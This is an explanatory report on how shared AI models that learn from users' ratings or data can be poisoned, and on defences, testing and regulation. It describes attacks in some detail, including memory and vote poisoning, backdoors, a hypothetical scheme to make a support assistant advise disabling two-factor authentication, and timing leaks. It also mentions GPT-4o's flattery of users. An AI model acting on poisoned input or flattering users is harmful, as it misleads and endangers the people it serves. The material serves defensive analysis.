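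Each of these memories belongs to one user, so a planted instruction affects only the person who clicked. The case isn't an example of one party harming another through a shared learner, which would require a memory shared between users, like the one the MINJA experiments attacked. But it shows that respectable companies will try to influence an assistant's later answers when the method is easy, and some of them might also try it on a model that learns from everyone's votes.

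### Near misses in 2026

In 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI search summary included the false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) attributes this to groups that spread misinformation for AI systems to collect, and describes a Reddit community on data poisoning with 46,000 followers. The misinformation probably did not change what the model had learned. Search summaries typically draw on web pages found when someone asks a question, so the model could have repeated a false post without training on it. In that case, removing the post from the search results would fix the answer.

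Such attacks may need very little text. *To głupsze, niż myślisz. Tak manipuluje się twoim chatbotem*, in the Polish magazine Krytyka Polityczna, describes research at Cornell University in which as few as 13 planted words could make an AI agent repeat manipulated content. One of the researchers said a passage of 11 to 15 words can be especially persuasive if it closely resembles the user's query. Some activists also hope to corrupt the training data of future models. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* treats the threat as serious but says that AI companies filter their data and that commercial systems are considerably harder to poison than one misleading web page would suggest.

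Another case shows how many accounts an attacker can use on a commercial service. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (30 September 2026) disclosed an operation that had begun by early July. The people behind it wanted to extract the models' hidden reasoning, probably to train or improve another model, and there is no indication that they tried to corrupt anything. OpenAI linked over 15,000 accounts to the activity, according to The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026). That many accounts could submit 750,000 ratings a day to the hypothetical service that accepts 50 a day from each account. The service's operator might well notice such a surge, but the attack on financial news described earlier needed only 100 poisoned examples.

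### Why so few cases are public

Usually only the operator can confirm an attack. Other users see a strange answer but not the data behind it, and they can't compare the model with a version trained without the attacker's contributions. Tay became famous because its offensive tweets were public, but even then outsiders couldn't establish what the model had learned.

The operator may not recognise an attack either. GPT-4o's flattery affected a huge number of conversations, and OpenAI still needed two days to decide that something was wrong. If a model slowly began recommending one brand of accounting software more often, the change could look like a normal shift in customers' tastes. Automated checks can also miss narrow attacks. Nelson and colleagues tested whether training on each new message made their filter less accurate. The test caught every dictionary-attack message without flagging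 any of 120 ordinary spam messages, but it couldn't distinguish ordinary spam from messages aimed at one future email, whose harm would appear only when that email arrived.

An operator that finds an attack has reasons not to disclose it. Bursztein advises giving attackers as little information as possible when they probe a system, and a detailed public report would tell them which methods worked and how the operator detected the attack. Publicity could also damage trust in the product. Breach-reporting rules often concern leaked personal data, but an attack with false ratings need not leak anything, so the operator may have no duty to disclose it.

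It is also possible that most attacks fail. Google could presumably measure what the four attempts did to Gmail's classifier, but Bursztein's account doesn't include the result.

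## Which defences limit one party's influence, and what do they cost?

Besides combining several classifiers, as Gmail did, the operator of a shared model can choose whose data the model learns from, limit and screen contributions, change how the model trains, inspect a checkpoint before release, and undo a bad update.

### Isolation

The surest way to keep one party's data out of another's answers is to give each party its own model. An alternative that trains and stores fewer parameters is to freeze a shared base model and train a small adapter for each party on that party's data alone. A common kind of adapter stores the change to a large parameter matrix as the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million parameters, two thin matrices of width 8 have 65,536 in total, or about 0.4% as many.

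The main drawback of isolation is therefore usually that companies can't learn from each other, rather than the extra storage. Suppose honest reports to the bus app have a standard deviation of 5 minutes around the truth, so an average of n reports is typically off by 5/√n minutes. An estimate pooled from thousands of companies has almost no random error, but it is off by 0.5 minutes if attackers supply 1 report in 20. A company with 25 reports of its own would be off by about 1 minute, so it would still do better in the pool. With 400 reports, it would typically be off by 0.25 minutes and would do better alone. The break-even point is 100 reports if the buses run equally late for every company, and lower if they don't.

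Isolation doesn't help against a dishonest employee, a stolen account, or poison that entered the base model before the operator froze it. Requests from different parties can still interfere with each other if the service processes them in one batch. If the operator later retrains the base model on everyone's records, each party can again influence the model the others use.

Some operators may settle on one model per organisation. Jackson and colleagues say Cursor is exploring ways to tailor Composer to particular organisations, mainly because their coding patterns differ. Such a model would exclude feedback from outsiders but give a dishonest colleague more influence. One programmer among 20 supplies about 5% of the feedback, compared with 0.0001% for one user of a service with a million users.

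### Limits on each party's influence

The operator of a shared model can cap what each party contributes. Suppose the bus app averages one report from each of 20 passengers and clips every report to between −2 and 2. If honest passengers report 0, one attacker can shift the average by at most 2/20 = 0.1, however large a number they send. If the attacker controls five of the 20 accounts by creating fake ones (Sybil accounts), they can shift the average by 0.5.

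A cap per account therefore works only as well as the operator can limit new accounts. If m fake accounts join n honest ones, they can shift the clipped average by 2m/(n + m), so a shift of 0.5 takes one fake account for every three honest ones. At a made-up price of $1 per account, that shift would cost about $6,700 on a route with 20,000 honest passengers and $7 on a route with 21.

Operators can make fake accounts harder to use by requiring a verified phone number or a payment, or by ignoring feedback from new accounts. Ignoring new accounts does little to stop a patient attacker, who can open accounts months ahead and leave them idle. Phone and payment checks are a bigger obstacle, but they also shut out honest people who lack a bank card or don't want to identify themselves. Companies that sign contracts with the operator are much harder to fake.

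Clipping also reduces the influence of honest parties who differ from the rest. If 18 passengers report 0 and two on a badly run branch line report 10, the true average is 1, but clipping reports at 2 lowers it to 0.2. The people a neural network serves worst often produce the largest gradients, so clipping can remove much of the correction they need.

Limiting the gap between a report and the current estimate also slows adaptation for everyone. Suppose the original running average limits this gap to 2 minutes, and every bus on a route suddenly starts running 10 minutes late. Each report then moves the estimate by at most 0.02 minutes, so the estimate takes 400 reports to reach 8 minutes, compared with 161 without the limit.

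Clipping worked best in the large federated simulations described earlier, where it limited the accuracy loss from realistic untargeted attacks to one percentage point. It did worse against the attack in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, and training longer on clean data beforehand didn't help. After 100 passes through clean data instead of 40, and with every entry of an update limited to 1, the model's accuracy was 89.91% under a crude attack but 25.45% under the accumulative one. A limit of 0.1 kept accuracy at 76.06% under the accumulative attack, but a stronger version reduced it to 64.74%.

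The median, the trimmed mean and Krum limit one party's influence in other ways, and MedBN limits influence within a batch. These defences can also work badly for the same minorities.

### Filtering

An operator can also reject suspicious data before the model learns from it. One method is to train two trial copies, one with a contribution and one without, and discard the contribution if it lowers accuracy on held-out data (examples the model never trains on). In the SpamBayes experiments, a test like this caught every dictionary-attack message but missed messages aimed at one future email.

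Targeted poisoning passes accuracy checks on held-out data because it barely changes average accuracy. With 10,000 held-out emails, an attack on one chosen email can lower accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points, and only if that email is in the test set. Retraining a neural network on the same data in a different order often changes its accuracy by more than that.

The method also takes a lot of computation, since it needs a trial run for every contribution. An operator with a million ratings could test them in groups of 1,000, but an attacker could then spread 100 poisoned ratings over 100 groups.

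Anomaly detection takes less computation because it looks only at the data. If a detector flags 90% of poisoned ratings and 1% of honest ones, then in a million ratings with 100 poisoned, it flags 90 poisoned and about 10,000 honest ratings. Suspending the accounts behind them would be unfair, since more than 99% of the flags are wrong. Leaving the flagged ratings out of training removes only 1% of the honest data, although people who write or behave unusually will lose a larger share of their ratings.

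If a detector catches 90 of 100 poisoned ratings, the ten that remain may be too few to have any effect. But an attacker who knows the detection rate can send 1,000 to get 100 through, or change the ratings until the detector accepts them. F-Secure's detector caught all 1,000 poisoned tables in one test, but the test didn't include such an attacker.

Some detectors learn from examples of known attacks, but defences designed for particular attacks may not generalise to new ones, as Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues warn in *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025). *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) reports a similar weakness in regression, where models predict numbers instead of categories. An attacker who knows the threshold of an accuracy alarm can keep the model's accuracy above it, as the accumulative attack does.

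### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits the effect of any record, whether or not it looks suspicious. It began as a way to protect people's data. A randomised training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets A and B that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

P(M(A) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(B) ∈ S) + δ

The number ε limits how much one record can change the probabilities, and δ allows a small chance that this limit fails. If δ is negligible, replacing k records multiplies the chance of any outcome by at most e^(kε). That includes outcomes such as "the filter accepts this particular spam message", so the operator doesn't have to guess the attacker's goal.

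Under differential privacy with ε = 0.1, ten poisoned records can raise the chance of an outcome from 1% to at most 2.7%. For fifty records, the same calculation gives a limit of 148%, which rules out nothing. Applying the guarantee to the chance that the outcome does not occur lowers the limit only to 99.3%.

Fifty records are one day's ratings from one account on the hypothetical service described earlier. The attack on financial news used 100 poisoned examples, and keeping 100 records from more than tripling a risk requires an ε of about 0.01. The operator could instead apply the guarantee to everything an account contributes, but this requires more noise, and 50 Sybil accounts would again make the limit useless.

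An attacker's records add up across updates. A service that retrains every five hours makes 144 updates in 30 days, so an attacker who places one record in each has placed 144, even though the guarantee for any single update still looks strict.

The main drawback of differential privacy is the noise it adds. Replacing one of 20 clipped bus reports can change their average by up to 4/20 = 0.2. The standard method for averages adds random noise with a typical size of 0.2/ε. At ε = 0.1 that is 2, as large as the clipping limit, so the average becomes useless. With 20,000 passengers, the typical noise at the same ε is only 0.002. Differential privacy therefore suits a large consumer service far better than a group of 20 hospitals.

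A common method for neural networks is DP-SGD, which clips the gradient from each training example and adds noise at every step. Sosnin and colleagues note that the operator has to choose the privacy settings in advance, and that the method can introduce discriminatory effects. Small groups are especially at risk, because they have few examples to stand out from the noise and clipping may shrink the gradients of the most informative ones. Adding noise to the model's answers instead lets the operator adjust the settings later, but usually reduces accuracy more for the same privacy.

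Clipping and noise may still stop an attack when the guaranteed limit is too weak to rule it out. Sosnin and colleagues cite audits in which attackers achieved less than the guarantees allowed. The same guarantee also limits what one party can learn about another's records by comparing checkpoints.

### Certified limits for models that keep learning

A certificate is a proof that no permitted attack can do more than a stated amount of harm. Bose and colleagues calculate certificates for online learning against an attacker who sees every past state of the model. Let ℓ(θ) be the harm when the model's parameters are θ, and let θ′ be the parameters after the next item. They look for a function λ and a number c such that

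ℓ(θ) + E[λ(θ′)] − λ(θ) ≤ c

for every possible θ and every item the attacker may send. Here E is the average over the random choice between an honest item and the attacker's. Adding this inequality over many steps cancels all the λ terms except the first and last, whose effect on the average disappears in the long run. The average harm therefore can't exceed c. Any suitable λ gives a valid limit, but a badly chosen one gives a limit too high to be useful.

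In the original bus app, suppose honest reports average 0 with a standard deviation of 5 minutes, each new report has a 5% chance of being fake, and fake reports must lie between −10 and 10 minutes. With λ a multiple of θ², the method certifies that the root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) stays below 0.71 minutes. This bound is close to the error that a simple attack can cause: an attacker who always reports 10 raises the error from about 0.35 to about 0.63 minutes.

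The certificate doesn't cover bursts of fake reports. Bose and colleagues assume that the chance of a poisoned item is the same at every step, but an attacker who sends 69 fake reports in a row moves the estimate to about 5. Before relying on the certificate, an operator would have to limit how many reports one party can send in a short time, or shuffle incoming reports.

Their experiments used small models. The first experiment estimated averages of 20-dimensional data. They chose a noise pattern using ten simulated data distributions, tested it on 50 others, and report that it did much better than no defence. That is surprising, because independent noise can't reduce the worst possible squared error of a running average. If the estimate is off by 3, its squared error is 9, but noise that changes the error to 2 or 4 with equal probability raises the average squared error to 10. The improvement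 may depend on the attacker they simulated.

The results for linear classifiers are easier to accept. Bose and colleagues used pairs of classes from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing pictures, with 1% to 5% of the training items poisoned. They adjusted the learning rate and the strength of regularisation, which pulls the parameters toward zero and so prevents them from growing without limit. To choose the settings, they minimised

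loss without an attack + κ × certified harm under attack

A larger κ gives more protection but lowers ordinary accuracy. The settings were chosen on some pairs of digits, such as 4 and 9, and tested on another pair, 1 and 7. Three kinds of attack always caused less harm than the certified limit.

Bose and colleagues also tested a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers so that training can favour the better ones. BERT, a pretrained language model, turned each prompt and answer into a list of features, which a linear formula converted into a score for helpfulness or correctness. Both the certificates and actual attacks showed that badly chosen settings left the formula vulnerable. This is the closest the method comes to a chatbot that learns from ratings, but the certificate covers only the linear formula and doesn't limit what a large language model might learn from the scores.

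*Abstract Gradient Training* calculates a region that contains every set of parameters that training could have reached under the permitted attacks. If every model in the region classifies an email correctly, no permitted attack could have caused a misclassification. If some don't, the result is inconclusive, because the region may include parameters that no attack could produce. The method can assess an existing training procedure without changing it.

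A third kind of certificate comes from voting. Suppose an operator divides its data among 101 separate models, and 80 of them classify an email as spam. An attacker has to change at least 30 votes to reverse the result, and each poisoned record can affect only the model trained on it, so the result is certain to survive 29 poisoned records. If all of an account's records go to the same model, the result survives 29 dishonest accounts, however many records each one sends. The drawback is that the operator has to train and run 101 models, each trained on about 1% of the data.

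### Release gates and staged rollout

A release gate can catch poison that got through training if the poison makes the model fail one of the gate's tests. The gate works best against broad damage, such as a fall in general accuracy, and against specific failures the operator has thought of. GPT-4o's flattery passed because no required test measured it, and a backdoor passes unless a test contains its trigger.

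A gate that compares each checkpoint only with the previous one can also miss slow damage. If it allows a loss of 0.1 percentage points per update, the model could lose more than 14 points over 144 updates while passing every check. Comparing each candidate with a fixed older checkpoint as well would prevent this.

With staged rollout, the operator first gives the new checkpoint to a small share of users and watches for problems. This can reveal failures that the gate's tests don't cover, but it takes time. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day and gives 1% of them to the new checkpoint, and 1% of conversations normally end in a complaint. If the new checkpoint doubles that rate, the service needs about 1,550 conversations for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, which takes under four hours. If the rate rises only from 1% to 1.1%, it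 needs about 86,000 conversations, which takes almost nine days. A service that updates every five hours would have released about 40 more checkpoints by then.

Even a nine-day trial would not reveal a backdoor whose trigger nobody uses during it. It would also miss false answers that users believe, because users have no reason to complain about them.

An operator that waits a week to inspect each version must either learn more slowly or train on reactions to an older checkpoint. Jackson and colleagues say that training on such reactions makes learning harder and raises the chance of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. They also say that the training signal is noisy and that training needs large batches. The conflict between inspection and timely learning may grow as agents take on longer tasks, since Jackson and colleagues expect some users to respond only every few hours.

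Frequent releases also produce more false alarms. If a gate wrongly rejects 1% of good checkpoints, an operator that releases one a month has to investigate a false alarm about once every eight years. An operator that releases one every five hours has to investigate one about every three weeks. One compromise is to update per-user adapters quickly and take more time to inspect the shared base, so that the fast updates affect only the person who caused them.

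### Rollback and removal

Rollback restores an earlier checkpoint. It works against any poisoning, including a backdoor that nobody understands, if the operator still has a checkpoint from before the attack. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore the previous GPT-4o after deciding to roll back.

Deciding how far to go back is harder, because an older checkpoint lacks more of what honest parties have taught the model. The operator must also remove the poisoned records from its logs, or the next update will train the model on them again. Honest users' records can also be a problem, because some users will have approved the poisoned model's false answers, and those ratings remain after the operator deletes the attacker's account.

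If the operator knows who the attacker was, it can try to remove only that party's influence. For the bus app, it can rerun the log without the attacker's reports. This also works in principle for a neural network, but the operator has to repeat all the training since the attacker's first update. Subtracting the attacker's updates isn't enough, because every later gradient depended on the parameters those updates had changed.

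Sosnin and colleagues describe SISA, a method that reduces the computation needed for retraining. It divides the data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines their outputs. With 20 equal shards and each party's records confined to one, removing a party requires retraining one model on about 5% of the data. Checkpoints saved during training can shorten this further. But each model learns from less data, which may reduce accuracy, and removing an attacker who has a Sybil account in every shard requires retraining all 20 models.

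Faster methods estimate how the parameters would differ without the unwanted records. Sosnin and colleagues warn that these estimates can be inaccurate for models with non-convex losses, such as neural networks. Differential privacy makes removal less urgent because it already limits each record's effect, but it often reduces accuracy too much.

### Defences for learned databases

A learned database usually returns the right records even when its model is wrong, so its operator can focus on limiting delay and memory use. For an index such as ALEX, the operator could cap each pointer array at 65,536 slots, about half a megabyte, and split crowded nodes at the middle key as a B-tree does. The attack that used 8.6 GB with a single array would have to fill more than 16,000 capped arrays to use the same memory. Lookups in crowded parts of the index would take a few extra steps.

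A query optimiser needs a limit on running time instead. The database could run the learned plan and the ordinary planner's choice side by side, with half the machine's capacity each, and stop when either finishes. If the two plans don't interfere, no query takes more than twice as long as the faster plan would alone. Poisoning the model can't break that limit, but the database wastes up to half of its capacity on duplicate work. The database could reduce that waste by starting the second plan only when the first has run for unusually long.

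These limits don't stop a timing attack, as the PGM-index showed. Constant-time replies, which take the same time regardless of the data, do stop it. According to *Differentially Private Learned Indexes* (2024), modern encrypted databases use algorithms whose work doesn't depend on the data, and pad every operation to the worst case. The paper notes that this conflicts with learned indexes, which are fast because they exploit patterns in the data. If most lookups take 1 microsecond and the slowest takes 5, a constant-time index makes all of them take 5.

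Random delays are easier to add but offer weaker protection. In the earlier example, raising the typical variation from 10 to 100 microseconds increases the number of lookups the attacker needs from 154,000 to about 15 million. A patient attacker could still make that many, and the added delay would be many times longer than the lookup itself. Rounding reply times up to a few fixed values can hide small gaps with less added delay, but an attacker may still detect a gap that pushes a reply from one value to the next.

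Information-flow tracking labels each piece of data with its owner and applies that label to anything computed from it. A rule can then block any reply to one customer that carries another customer's label. This works well for separate records, but after one model update based on everyone's queries, every parameter may carry every customer's label. Enforcing the rule strictly would then block all the model's output or force the operator to give each customer a separate model. The labels can still help an operator find unexpected paths between customers, or work out which models to retrain after removing a customer.

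Schuster and colleagues call leakage inherent in shared learned components, and none of these defences avoids it without a significant drawback. Constant-time replies would stop a customer from detecting the speed-up from other people's queries, but would also remove it. An operator can reduce the harm by sharing the component only among parties who already trust each other, such as departments of one company, or by adding enough noise that a single query barely affects anyone's delays.

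## What can be checked before such a system goes live?

A test before launch examines one checkpoint. If the operator retrains the model every night, the next year will produce 365 more that the test did not cover. A release gate can examine these one at a time, but an operator deciding whether to launch needs to know how much harm one party could do through future updates. That depends on the update procedure U as well as the parameters θ.

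Let b be an attack budget and h the harm to the other parties, such as the share of their questions that get dangerous answers. The operator wants to know

H(b) = the largest value of h(with attack) − h(without attack)

over all the attacks that a party could carry out with budget b. Both terms come from running the same update procedure on the same honest data. A test of θ alone can't reveal H(b), because a checkpoint that answers every test question correctly may still be easy to corrupt.

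### Three steps for finding the risks

The operator first has to work out which attacks to test. Schuster and colleagues propose doing this in three steps:

1. Find the parts of the system that learn. For each one, list the information flows that learning adds and the guarantees that it removes.
2. Ask which attacks those flows and missing guarantees make possible.
3. Trace each attack through the rest of the system to a harm that another party would suffer.

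An information flow is any path by which one party's data can affect what another party observes, including delays. Bao, for example, adds such a path because past queries can affect running times. ALEX removes a B-tree's guarantee of modest memory use.

In the first step, the analyst compares the learned system with an ordinary version of the same system, to avoid blaming learning for a weakness that the ordinary version also has. In the third step, the analyst removes attacks that achieve nothing. When an index predicts the wrong position, for example, the lookup usually takes a few extra comparisons, and without the third step the analyst would count every such error as a vulnerability.

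Schuster and colleagues applied the steps to nine classes of system, then chose three of the weaknesses and built working attacks on them: the ALEX crash and the two timing leaks described earlier. The attacks show that the method can find real problems, but three chosen examples can't show how many of the other suspected weaknesses are false alarms, or how many real ones the survey missed.

They also admit that the method is manual and needs expertise in both machine learning and the system under examination. Someone with only one kind of expertise could easily miss something. A database engineer may not expect a model to retain traces of a query, and a machine-learning specialist may not know that splitting a crowded node can double the size of an array.

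### A support assistant for 200 companies

The same steps can be tried on a language model. Suppose an operator sells a customer-support assistant to 200 companies. Visitors to a company's website type questions, the assistant answers using that company's support pages, and visitors rate the answers. Every night the operator trains the shared model on the day's 50,000 ratings.

The operator also uses a small model, called a router, to decide whether a question can go to a cheap language model or needs an expensive one. A third model discards ratings that look like spam. The router and the spam filter both retrain nightly on everyone's data, so the first step identifies three shared learners, although customers would probably describe the product as a single learner.

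It also corrects the list of parties. The 200 companies have signed contracts, but their visitors supply the ratings, so anyone who opens a chat window can influence the model.

| Flow that learning adds | Lost guarantee | Possible attack | Harm to another party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings change the shared model's answers | Strangers' votes can't change a company's answers | Approve dangerous advice whenever it appears | Another company's customer follows the advice |
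| Conversations enter the training data | One company's conversations stay out of another's answers | Coax the model into repeating what it learned | A stranger obtains a customer's details |
| Ratings change the router's choices | A question's route doesn't depend on other people's votes | Approve the cheap model's poor answers | Other customers get worse answers |
| Past questions change response times | A delay reveals nothing about what others asked earlier | Time the same question before and after an update | A competitor learns what someone has been asking |
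| Ratings change the spam filter | The filter treats honest voters alike | Send obvious spam that imitates a rival's customers | The filter discards the rival's real feedback |

In the first row, the assistant occasionally suggests that people who can't log in turn off two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code sent to a phone. To make this advice more common, a thief with stolen passwords asks about login problems in many different wordings and approves every answer that contains it. After the nightly update, customers of the other companies see the advice more often. Some follow it, and the thief logs in to their accounts.

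The attack seems plausible because the model already gives this advice sometimes, and the votes in Hillel and colleagues' experiments worked best on behaviors the model already showed.

The team can check each step of this attack. If the assistant must copy login instructions word for word from each company's support pages, the votes can't change those instructions and the team can rule out the attack. The timing attack in the fourth row may also be of little use to an attacker, since it would reveal only that one of 200 companies has had questions about refunds. It would matter more if the questions were about a product that only one company sells.

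An average over all subjects would hide the first attack. If the thief supplies 100 of one night's 50,000 ratings, they make up only 0.2% of the total. But if honest visitors rate 40 answers about login problems that night, the thief supplies 100 of the 140 ratings on that subject, or 71%. The team should measure harm separately for each subject where a wrong answer would be serious.

### Replaying the update loop

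The operator can estimate the harm by running two copies of the service on conversations recorded during a pilot. One copy also receives ratings from a simulated hostile party. After 30 nightly updates, both copies answer the same questions from the other companies' accounts, and the difference between their answers is the estimate.

The recordings are an imperfect substitute for live users because they contain visitors' reactions only to the answers given at the time. Once a copy of the model starts giving different answers, the operator could pay people to rate them or have another model simulate visitors. Simulated visitors cost less, but they may be easier or harder to mislead than real ones.

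Suppose the assistant normally gives the dangerous advice in 2% of its answers about login problems, and the operator wants to detect a rise to 5%. The operator needs about 590 answers from each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. Those answers come from only one pair of training runs, and training involves chance, so the operator should also repeat the entire replay.

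If 30 independent replays of an attack all stay below the permitted level of harm, the operator can be 95% confident that the attack exceeds that level less than about one time in ten. Lowering that limit to one in 100 would take 299 such replays. With 30 updates per replay and an hour of computing per update, they would need almost 9,000 machine-hours. Shorter replays take less computing but could end just before a sudden switch to false answers, like the switches Churina and colleagues observed.

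The operator should then repeat the test with different attack budgets and plot the results. Here is an invented set:

| Hostile ratings over 30 nights | Answers about login problems that contain the dangerous advice |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 10 | 2% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 41% |

If other companies' visitors ask 500 such questions a day, a rise from 2% to 9% means 35 more dangerous answers a day. If the operator decided before the test to accept at most 5%, the attacker needs between 100 and 1,000 ratings to exceed the limit, and more tests at values in between would narrow that range.

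The next step is to work out who could submit 1,000 ratings. If each visitor can rate 50 answers a day, one person can do it in 20 days, and the operator shouldn't launch. The operator could instead accept ratings only from people who have bought something, with a limit of two a day each. Each account could then submit 60 ratings in 30 days, so an attacker would need 17 accounts with purchases. The operator would have to run the test again, because the new rule also removes many honest ratings.

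Timing also matters, as the bus app showed, so the replay should include steady voting, an early burst and a late burst. It should also continue after the hostile votes stop, so that the operator can see how many nights the damage lasts.

### Influence, leaks and recovery

In a second kind of test, the operator trains the model with and without one company's data and compares the results. This doesn't require guessing what an attacker wants. If omitting a company with 0.5% of the ratings changes a fifth of the answers that other companies get on some subject, a hostile company could probably do a lot of harm on that subject. A small change is only weak evidence of safety, because the omitted company wasn't trying to influence anyone's answers.

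Leaving out each of the 200 companies in turn would mean retraining the model 200 times. The operator could start with the largest companies and those that dominate an unusual subject. It should always compare complete training sets, because a copy trained on one company's data alone can hide a backdoor like the one Clarke and colleagues found.

To test for leaked conversations, the operator can plant an invented six-digit number in one company's data and try to recover it through another company's account. Without a leak, an attacker would need a median of about 500,000 guesses. In the *Truth Serum* experiment, poisoning cut the number of guesses by a factor of 39, so the replays that include an attack should also include planted numbers.

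Such tests can also expose a faulty privacy guarantee. Suppose an attacker comparing two checkpoints correctly detects a planted record 60% of the time, with false alarms in 5% of the cases where the record is absent. If δ is negligible, the definition of differential privacy requires

ε ≥ ln(0.60 / 0.05) ≈ 2.5

If ε = 1, no attacker with the same false-alarm rate could detect the record more than about 14% of the time. An operator that had promised this ε would know something was wrong if an attacker exceeded that limit over enough trials to rule out chance.

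For the router, the operator can train one copy with a company's questions and one without, then time replies through another company's account. Suppose the cheap model answers in 0.8 seconds, the expensive one in 2.5, and random delays typically vary by 1 second. If the first company's questions changed the route of a test question, testers could tell the two copies apart with about 97.5% accuracy from six measurements, far fewer than in the database example. They should choose their timing signal on one set of runs and measure its accuracy on another, because a signal can look accurate by chance on the runs used to choose it.

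The operator should also rehearse recovery. One team uses simulated votes to teach a test copy a harmless but recognisable habit, such as ending replies with an odd phrase. Another team, which doesn't know when the votes began, has to notice the habit and restore a clean checkpoint. The rehearsal should continue until the next nightly update has run, because the habit may return if the hostile votes are still in the log.

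If recovery took about three days, as it did with the flattering version of GPT-4o, nightly updates would produce three more checkpoints and 150,000 more ratings in that time, many of them reactions to a corrupted model. If an attack began 40 nights ago and only the last 30 checkpoints are kept, the operator has no clean checkpoint to restore.

Some of these checks are proposals from the literature, and the rest are inferences from published attacks or incidents. No study described here has tested the whole set on a live service.

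| Check | Basis |
|---|---|
| Search for added flows, attacks and harm | A proposal by Schuster and colleagues |
| Replay with a hostile party | An inference from attacks such as Hillel and colleagues' voting experiments |
| Harm plotted against attack budget | An inference from experiments that varied the amount of poison, such as those by Souly and colleagues |
| Training with and without one company | An extension of Nelson and colleagues' filter, which tested individual emails |
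| Planted numbers | An inference from the *Truth Serum* experiment |
| Timing comparison | An inference from the timing attacks by Schuster and colleagues |
| Recovery rehearsal | An inference from OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o rollback |

### When the simulated attacker is too weak

Testers try only the attacks they think of, while a real attacker can study the defence and adapt. Nguyen and Nguyen, for example, roughly tripled their success rate against the adaptation method CoTTA by changing how they prepared their pictures. An operator that had stopped testing after the first attempt would have badly underestimated the risk.

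A replay finds the largest harm among the attacks that the testers tried. H(b) in the earlier formula is the largest harm among all possible attacks, so the replay's result is a lower bound on H(b), apart from measurement error.

A simulated attack gives only a lower bound on the damage a real attacker could do, but that can be enough to decide against launching. If a simple simulated attacker can use one visitor's ratings to raise the rate of dangerous advice from 2% to 9%, a more capable one can do at least as much damage. Simulated attacks are less reliable for comparing two defences, because the one that looks better against a simple attack may do worse against an adaptive one.

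This argument works only if the simulated attacker has no more access than a real one. Testers who can read the parameters or everyone's conversations may cause harm that no visitor could. Giving a separate team that access, and several attempts to get around the defences, is still worthwhile. If even that team stays below the limit with a generous budget, the operator has good evidence for launching, though not proof. Certificates can give an upper bound, but Bose and colleagues' method could cover only the router, and only if the router is a simple linear classifier.

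For the support assistant, the operator could set conditions such as these before seeing any results:

| Risk | Evidence for launching | Reason to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous advice | It stays below 5% at ten times one visitor's budget, even after testers adapt | One visitor can push it above 5% |
| Leaked conversations | Planted numbers are no easier to guess than random ones, even with a hostile party present | Testers recover a number through another company's account |
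| Timing | Testers do no better than chance at detecting an identifiable company's questions | They can reliably tell what that company asked |
| Recovery | Staff restore a clean service within a day and the planted habit doesn't return | No clean checkpoint exists, or the next update restores the habit |

Some results will fall between the two columns. One visitor might stay below the limit while 20 together exceed it, and the operator would have to judge how likely a group of 20 is. After a refusal, the operator could still launch the assistant with nightly training switched off, and turn it on later for the parts that pass.

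### What official documents require

An operator can use NIST's taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), as a checklist in step two, since it covers poisoning, adversarial inputs and breaches of privacy. It also covers harm between users, because its category for malicious updates in federated learning includes one party corrupting a model that others share. Vassilev and colleagues describe the taxonomy as a common language that should inform "other standards and future practice guides". It imposes no requirements itself, so it sets no limit on harm between users and no test that a system has to pass before launch.

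Article 15 of the EU's AI Act applies only to systems the law classifies as high-risk. According to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems need appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle, so passing a test at launch isn't enough. Two of the article's provisions are especially relevant to shared models that keep learning.

Paragraph 4 covers systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, defined as "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", and must address any that remain. This duty applies even when no attacker is involved. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) gives the example of a film recommender whose suggestions change viewers' preferences and therefore the data it receives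 later. The paper discusses this under non-adversarial robustness, which concerns changes that nobody causes deliberately.

Paragraph 5 covers deliberate attacks. It requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to threats including data poisoning, as well as resilience against attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. That wording fits an intruder better than a visitor whom the operator invited to rate answers, though a regulator could reasonably argue that the invitation doesn't authorise manipulating the model. Neither paragraph explicitly mentions one user harming another, although both could cover such a case.

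These duties don't apply yet. The European Union postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), signed on 8 July 2026. The National Law Review reports that the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for employment and credit assessment, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems built into regulated products, the law firm Garrigues gives a date of 2 August 2028. An ordinary support assistant probably wouldn't count as high-risk, but one that helped decide who gets a loan could.

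The AI Act also covers how to certify a model that will change. Under Article 43, a provider can describe future changes during the initial assessment, and changes that stay within that description don't require a new assessment. The provider therefore has a reason to assess the update procedure before launch, because otherwise it can't say which changes to expect.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a similar approach to medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application for each. FDA guidance from December 2024 recommends that the plan contain a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol should cover how the manufacturer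 collects data, retrains the model, evaluates its performance and releases the update.

The guidance recommends that changes be specific and that the manufacturer be able to verify and validate them. Retraining a scanner's software on images from a new machine could meet that standard. A plan for a device to learn each night whatever users approve of would be much harder to justify, because the manufacturer couldn't say in advance what the device would learn.

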